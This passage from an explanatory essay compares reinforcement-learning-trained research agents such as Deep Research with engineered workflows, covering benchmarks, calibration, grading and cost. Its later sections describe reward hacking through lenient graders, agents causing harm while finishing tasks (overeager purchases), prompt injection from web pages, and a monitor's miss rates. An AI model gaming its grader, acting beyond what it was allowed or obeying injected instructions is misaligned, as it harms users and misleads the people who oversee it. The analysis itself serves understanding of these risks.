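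This is good evidence that reinforcement learning is not the only way to optimise for an outcome. Tobin's premise about optimisation applies to GEPA too, because the final score determines which prompts it keeps. But the study compares two ways of improving workflows whose structure people had already fixed, so it does not test Fulford's claim that a model should learn to choose the steps.

The reinforcement learning runs were also short by the standards of agent training. Zheng and colleagues made 4,096 attempts in each training step, so 24,000 attempts would have covered fewer than six of their steps. Pu and colleagues used more than ten times as many. The set-up can also matter a great deal. In one of their tests, cutting the number of attempts per task in each round from 32 to 8 lowered the score by 16.4 points. A longer or better-tuned run might have closed the gap with GEPA, though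 Agrawal and colleagues got a similar result when they updated all the model's weights instead of a small added set.

Their comparison may still be more relevant for a company with a small budget. GEPA also works on models whose weights a company cannot change. It raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini on the same tasks from 53.0% to 65.2%.

### Workflows around models already trained as agents

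By 2026, developers could build workflows on models that had already learned to use tools. These workflows also benefit from training, so the contrast between them and trained agents is less clear.

In the AppWorld results that Pu and colleagues collected, ASSAY completed 89.3% of the standard tasks, and the trained 14-billion-parameter model scored 86.9% in its leaderboard run. ASSAY is a workflow that gives Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 written descriptions of useful skills and hides those that don't help with the current task. Most of its score came from Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model that Anthropic had already trained. Sonnet 4.5 scored 83.9% in a plain ReAct loop, so ASSAY's additions raised the score by only about 5 points.

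The base model can easily matter more than the design of the workflow. CUGA, which divides the work among several agents, scored 73.2% with the older GPT-4.1, less than Sonnet 4.5 scored alone. HCL-GP scored 98.2% with the newer Sonnet 4.6, but it worked on related tasks together and could debug its solutions during the test, so its score isn't comparable with the others.

The leading GAIA result from June 2026 also can't be credited to training or workflow design alone. Its entry lists four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

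A strong model does not guarantee a strong system, however. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, built an open reproduction of Deep Research. With GPT-5, it scored 62.8% on GAIA and cost about $360 to run, according to the Princeton leaderboard page *HF Open Deep Research*. The original Deep Research had scored higher in February 2025 with an early version of o3. One possible reason is that OpenAI had trained Deep Research with its own browser and Python tools, while GPT-5 was using Hugging Face's. But the gap is under five points, and the two runs may have differed in other ways, such as how many steps each system could take.

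## Where does end-to-end training fall short?

In its launch announcement, OpenAI contrasted a quick summary with the "well-documented, verified answer" that Deep Research could give. It also admitted that the model sometimes invented facts or drew wrong conclusions, could struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour, and often failed to convey how uncertain it was. Citing internal evaluations, the company said the model made things up notably less often than earlier ChatGPT models, but it gave no rates.

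Fulford mentioned these weaknesses again in the March 2025 talk to the OpenAI Forum and described another. If a user asks for research on 50 things, the model may cover only ten because it "knows it has limited context", meaning it can work with only a limited amount of text at once. About a month earlier, Fulford had told Sequoia Capital that users could give the model "loads of different requirements" and it would meet all of them.

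A reader can catch an invented fact by opening the cited link and finding that the source doesn't support it. An accurately cited rumour passes that check, and Fulford acknowledged that the model could trust a poor source. Checking 60 citations at two minutes each also takes two hours, which uses up much of the time the agent saved. If the model reliably marked its doubtful claims, the reader could check only those, so poor calibration makes the other two weaknesses take longer to catch.

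### How rewards can teach overconfidence

A reward for the final answer may encourage unfounded confidence. Suppose an agent working on the EMNLP task has found a paper that it rates as 30% likely to be the right one. If the grader gives 1 for the right title and 0 for anything else, naming the paper scores 0.3 on average, while saying it hasn't found the answer scores 0. Training then favours giving an answer, however weak the evidence is.

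Developers can change this by deducting *c* points for a wrong answer. If *p* is the chance of being right, answering now pays only when

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c* > 0, or *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

If a wrong answer loses one point, the agent should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. If it loses three points, the threshold rises to 75%. OpenAI has not said how it graded wrong answers, so the lack of such a penalty is only a possible cause of the poor calibration. Adding a penalty stays within reinforcement learning, but it requires a grader that knows which answers are wrong. Checking a long report with dozens of claims is much harder than comparing two titles.

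### Work that is hard to score

Tobin told Sequoia Capital that nothing was stopping the team's recipe from scaling to increasingly complex tasks. But his condition that developers must be able to define a reward rules out more tasks than it may seem to.

In the July 2025 interview with Sequoia Capital, Fulford described how a colleague had asked ChatGPT agent to estimate OpenAI's valuation and build a financial model with projections. After 28 minutes it delivered a spreadsheet, a summary and a slide deck. Fulford hoped the result was correct, "because it had quite an ambitious projection for us". A grader can check the formulas and compare past revenue with the sources, but would have to wait years to check the projection, and competent analysts would disagree about it today. The hosts could judge the slide deck straight away, though, and they were impressed.

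OpenAI gave companies similar warnings when it let them train its models this way. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* requires clear tasks with verifiable answers. *Reinforcement fine-tuning* recommends testing whether qualified experts, working independently from the same information, reach the same answer. If they don't, the task may be too ambiguous. Many of the questions people commission research to answer would fail this test.

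One reply is to split the work into parts that a grader can check, as rubrics do. For the valuation, a rubric could reward sourced figures, working formulas and a range of growth scenarios. This would train the agent to be careful, but it would do less to teach it which scenario is most plausible.

Another reply is to have experts grade the reports, but that is slow. The AppWorld training run by Pu and colleagues used about 259,000 attempts. Grading that many reports at 20 minutes each would take experts about 86,000 hours, or 43 working years. Ashvin Nair, who worked on OpenAI's o1 and o3 and now leads model development at the coding company Cursor, says in Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025) that training on human feedback is a side branch because developers can't put much computing power into it. Developers can train another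 model to imitate the experts' grades, but the agent then learns to write reports that this model scores highly, not necessarily ones the experts would.

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what AI can do in real use. This is because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to specify precisely, grade automatically and optimise for, and that need little time or money. Most of these properties also make a task suitable for reinforcement learning, so the comparisons between trained agents and workflows come largely from tasks where training should do best.

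When questions have short answers, developers can also run an agent many times and take the most common answer. OpenAI did this with Deep Research on the GAIA benchmark, using 64 runs per question. This raised the score from 67.36% to 72.57%, and from 47.6% to 58.03% on the hardest questions. The method doesn't work for reports such as company valuations, because repeated runs don't produce a most common answer.

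### When the grader becomes the target

Tobin's maxim that "you get what you optimize for" also describes what can go wrong. Training optimises the grader's score, and a model can raise that score without doing what the designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

The cargo-bike rubric gave four of its ten points for explaining why two sales estimates differ. An agent could write that the larger estimate "probably includes bikes without motors" without opening the methodology page. If the grader reads only the report and finds the explanation plausible, the agent gets all four points. Training then rewards plausible explanations, whether or not the agent checked them.

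OpenAI's guide to reinforcement fine-tuning contains a small example of how this can happen. A model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy with a label (yes, no or needs review) and an explanation. The label counts for half the score, and a second model grades the explanation from 0 to 1. One question is whether the company encrypts data in transit. The policy doesn't mention it, so the right label is "needs review".

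Under the grading instructions, an explanation that asserts such encryption without support scores 0.5, a vague statement that encryption protects all data scores 0.25, and a denial scores 0. Suppose the model makes four attempts, all with the wrong label, and the explanations score 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. Each attempt's total reward is half its explanation score, so the mean reward is 0.125. Under the simple update described earlier, the unsupported assertion gets a weight of +0.125 and becomes more likely, while the vague answers get 0 and the denial gets −0.125.

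A correct answer would score 1, so training should reinforce it once the model finds one. But on hard tasks, where no attempt is fully correct, partial credit can reward whichever wrong answer looks most convincing.

Lucky guesses cause a related problem, and OpenAI advises companies to make their tasks "guess-proof". With three possible labels, a model that ignores the policy and guesses will still be right about a third of the time, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the guess. The EMNLP task is much less vulnerable because an agent is unlikely to guess the title of an obscure paper.

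Fulford said the team wanted to train ChatGPT agent on tasks as diverse as possible. Variety helps keep the agent from exploiting the quirks of a single grader, because a trick that works on one grader will often fail on another. But it does not help against habits that nearly all graders reward, such as a confident tone or a long list of citations, and it could even strengthen them because they raise scores across tasks. This matters more if the graders share many flaws, as they probably do if language models do most of the grading.

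People can make the same mistake. Nair did a PhD on reinforcement learning between 2017 and 2022, when the field seemed to be advancing quickly, but now thinks researchers overfitted heavily to their benchmarks. New methods came with extra settings, which researchers implicitly tuned until the scores rose. Nair thinks much of that work has found little use since.

### How far skills carry over

Nair also told Latent Space that reinforcement learning can make a language model the best in the world at the tasks it trains on, but that the gains don't extend much further. In 2022, Nair would have assumed that AI was solved if a model could win gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. By the time of the interview in December 2025, models had reached that level, but companies were still struggling to automate ordinary programming jobs.

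Nair concluded that developers should include economically useful tasks in training. Fulford had said much the same in March 2025, so this supports the case for training on real tasks, but it counts against the hope that one round of training will cover tasks it left out.

Sun and Nair could both be right about transfer, though they seem to disagree. Sun reported transfer between research, computer use and slides, but OpenAI had trained its agent on all three, so Sun was describing how trained skills help one another. Nair doubted that skills would transfer to tasks outside the training, but also expected some generalisation from training on many kinds of work together. Each view suits the employer of the person who holds it, since OpenAI was selling a general agent and Nair had joined a company that builds models for programmers.

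A well-trained agent can still fail because it lacks information. Nair spent about a year at OpenAI studying how to adjust training settings as models grow, and much of the resulting expertise is a memory of hundreds of graphs. An agent could not take over that job without those graphs. For such work, Nair thinks the bottleneck is getting the information into the product. OpenAI took a step toward this in February 2026 by letting users connect Deep Research to other apps.

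Rich Sutton, whose essay "The Bitter Lesson" resembles part of Tobin's argument, has a more basic objection. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he complains that language models stop learning after release. A user's correction may stay in the conversation or in a stored note, but it doesn't change the model's weights. Sutton and his former student Javed argue that the world is far too complex for any training to cover in advance, so a system has to keep learning from its own experience.

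Javed adds that human expertise limits the current method even when models generate the training data, because people still decide which data are good. Javed asks who would make the data if the engineers at the big laboratories all went on vacation. By this argument, Sutton's essay counts against Fulford and Tobin's own practice, since people chose Deep Research's tasks and graders. Sutton calls large language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, because they made good use of computing power but rely on a finite store of human text.

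Huang, who also hosted this interview, replied that shared skills could be stored in the weights and personal details in the context. She also pointed to self-driving car companies that had trained largely in simulation. Javed answered that large teams of engineers had to build those simulators and correct them whenever they didn't match real driving conditions.

One difficulty with continual learning is that updating a whole model on a single new example can damage what the model has already learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Cursor avoids this by pooling data from many users. Nair said Cursor updates its code-completion model about every two hours. Javed considers this continual learning but calls it inefficient, because one user can't teach a personal version of the model.

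Sutton proposes giving each weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change, and regularly adding new units with random weights. Javed says developers would have to train a new model from scratch to use these methods. The two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such systems, and Sutton hopes for results in the next couple of years.

Their objection is fairly weak for one-off research, since an agent with a browser can look up new facts without changing its weights. It matters more for an assistant that does the same job for months and should stop repeating its mistakes. Fulford said memory and personalisation were important next steps for agents, and that Deep Research didn't always work well when people made several requests in one conversation.

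### Harm on the way to a finished task

Deep Research could only read the web, which limited the damage it could do. ChatGPT agent can also buy things, fill in forms and use a person's accounts. Fulford warned that such an agent could do harm while completing its task. For example, an agent asked to buy one item might order a hundred different options to make sure the person is satisfied.

A reward for the result alone would not discourage this, because the buyer does get a suitable item. Developers can subtract a penalty for each unwanted purchase:

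reward = success − λ × (number of unwanted purchases)

Here λ sets how heavily each penalty counts. But someone has to think of a harm before they can write a penalty for it. Fulford and Tobin argued against workflows because people can't foresee every step of a task. Penalties have the same problem, since people can't foresee every harmful step either.

Chu said the agent was sometimes "a bit too overeager" to complete a task and that scams could still fool it. One danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions on a web page for the model to follow. OpenAI trained its agents to resist this and also added several safeguards.

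The agent asks the user before it takes a destructive action or when it needs a login. This leaves the decision with a person only if the agent recognises which actions need permission. Frequent questions would also defeat the purpose of a tool that people leave to work for half an hour.

A separate monitor stops the run if it detects suspicious behaviour, such as a visit to a strange website. Chu compared it to antivirus software, because OpenAI can update it quickly when new attacks appear, and admitted that it can't catch everything. Suppose one task in 10,000 encounters an attack, and the monitor stops 95% of attacks but also 1% of harmless tasks. Out of a million tasks, five attacks would get through and about 10,000 harmless tasks would end early. A stricter monitor would let fewer attacks through but stop more harmless tasks.

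Since February 2026, users of Deep Research have also been able to restrict its searches to sites they trust. Fulford had said in March 2025 that the model would try to keep to the sources a user named but wouldn't always succeed. A restriction built into the search tool would enforce that limit reliably, in line with Tobin's advice to keep hard rules out of the model. But it leaves users with part of the job of telling authoritative sources from rumour, since they have to know which sites deserve trust. It also limits the wide searching that made the agent useful for obscure facts.

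The trained agent has taken over some work that a separate model used to do. In the original Deep Research, GPT-4o asked the clarifying questions, always before the work began. Fulford described ChatGPT agent as asking questions itself, only when needed, and accepting corrections halfway through. Sun said that most of the training had focused on completing tasks from a full set of instructions, so this skill may have carried over. There is still good reason to keep separate checks on actions, because a bad purchase can do much more harm than a badly chosen question, which wastes a minute of the user's time.

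### Cost, and who can use the method

OpenAI called Deep Research "very compute intensive" at launch and capped its most expensive personal plan at 100 requests a month. In April 2025 it raised that limit to 250 and gave free users five, with the help of a cheaper version based on the smaller model o4-mini.

Fulford said only three or four researchers worked on Deep Research for most of the project, and Chu put the computer-use team at about six to eight, though they could draw on OpenAI's models, engineers and computing. Even so, some training runs for ChatGPT agent failed. Sun blamed the strain of running so many virtual machines at once and the agent's new tools, whereas the team already knew Deep Research's browser and Python tools well.

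For a while, other companies could try a simpler version. OpenAI introduced reinforcement fine-tuning in late 2024, and PromptLayer's *OpenAI RL Fine-Tuning* (2025) quotes a researcher who called it "RL for the masses". A company supplied tasks and a grader, and OpenAI ran the training. OpenAI suggested starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples. It charged only for training steps it completed and kept, according to VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise’s own version of OpenAI’s o4-mini reasoning*. But the service worked only with o4-mini, so a company had to weigh the gain from fine-tuning it against the advantage of using a stronger model without fine-tuning.

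In a talk published by InfoQ, OpenAI's fine-tuning team advised developers to improve an agent's tools and tool descriptions first, then train the model end to end on their own tasks if they still wanted better performance. Fulford says training suits flexible jobs with many edge cases, and the team's advice adds what to try before training.

OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. It stopped accepting new customers on May 7, 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Their trained models will work only until OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI also plans to shut down Agent Builder, its visual tool for designing workflows, on November 30, 2026, so the end of self-serve fine-tuning isn't clear evidence in favor of workflows.

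Companies can still train open models. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes how the investment firm Bridgewater started from Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. Because experts' time was expensive, Bridgewater first trained a model on labels from non-experts and tested it on the same examples. Experts then reviewed only the examples where the model disagreed with the labels. This finds isolated mistakes with little expert time, but if the non-experts consistently made the same error, the model could learn it, and no expert would see it.
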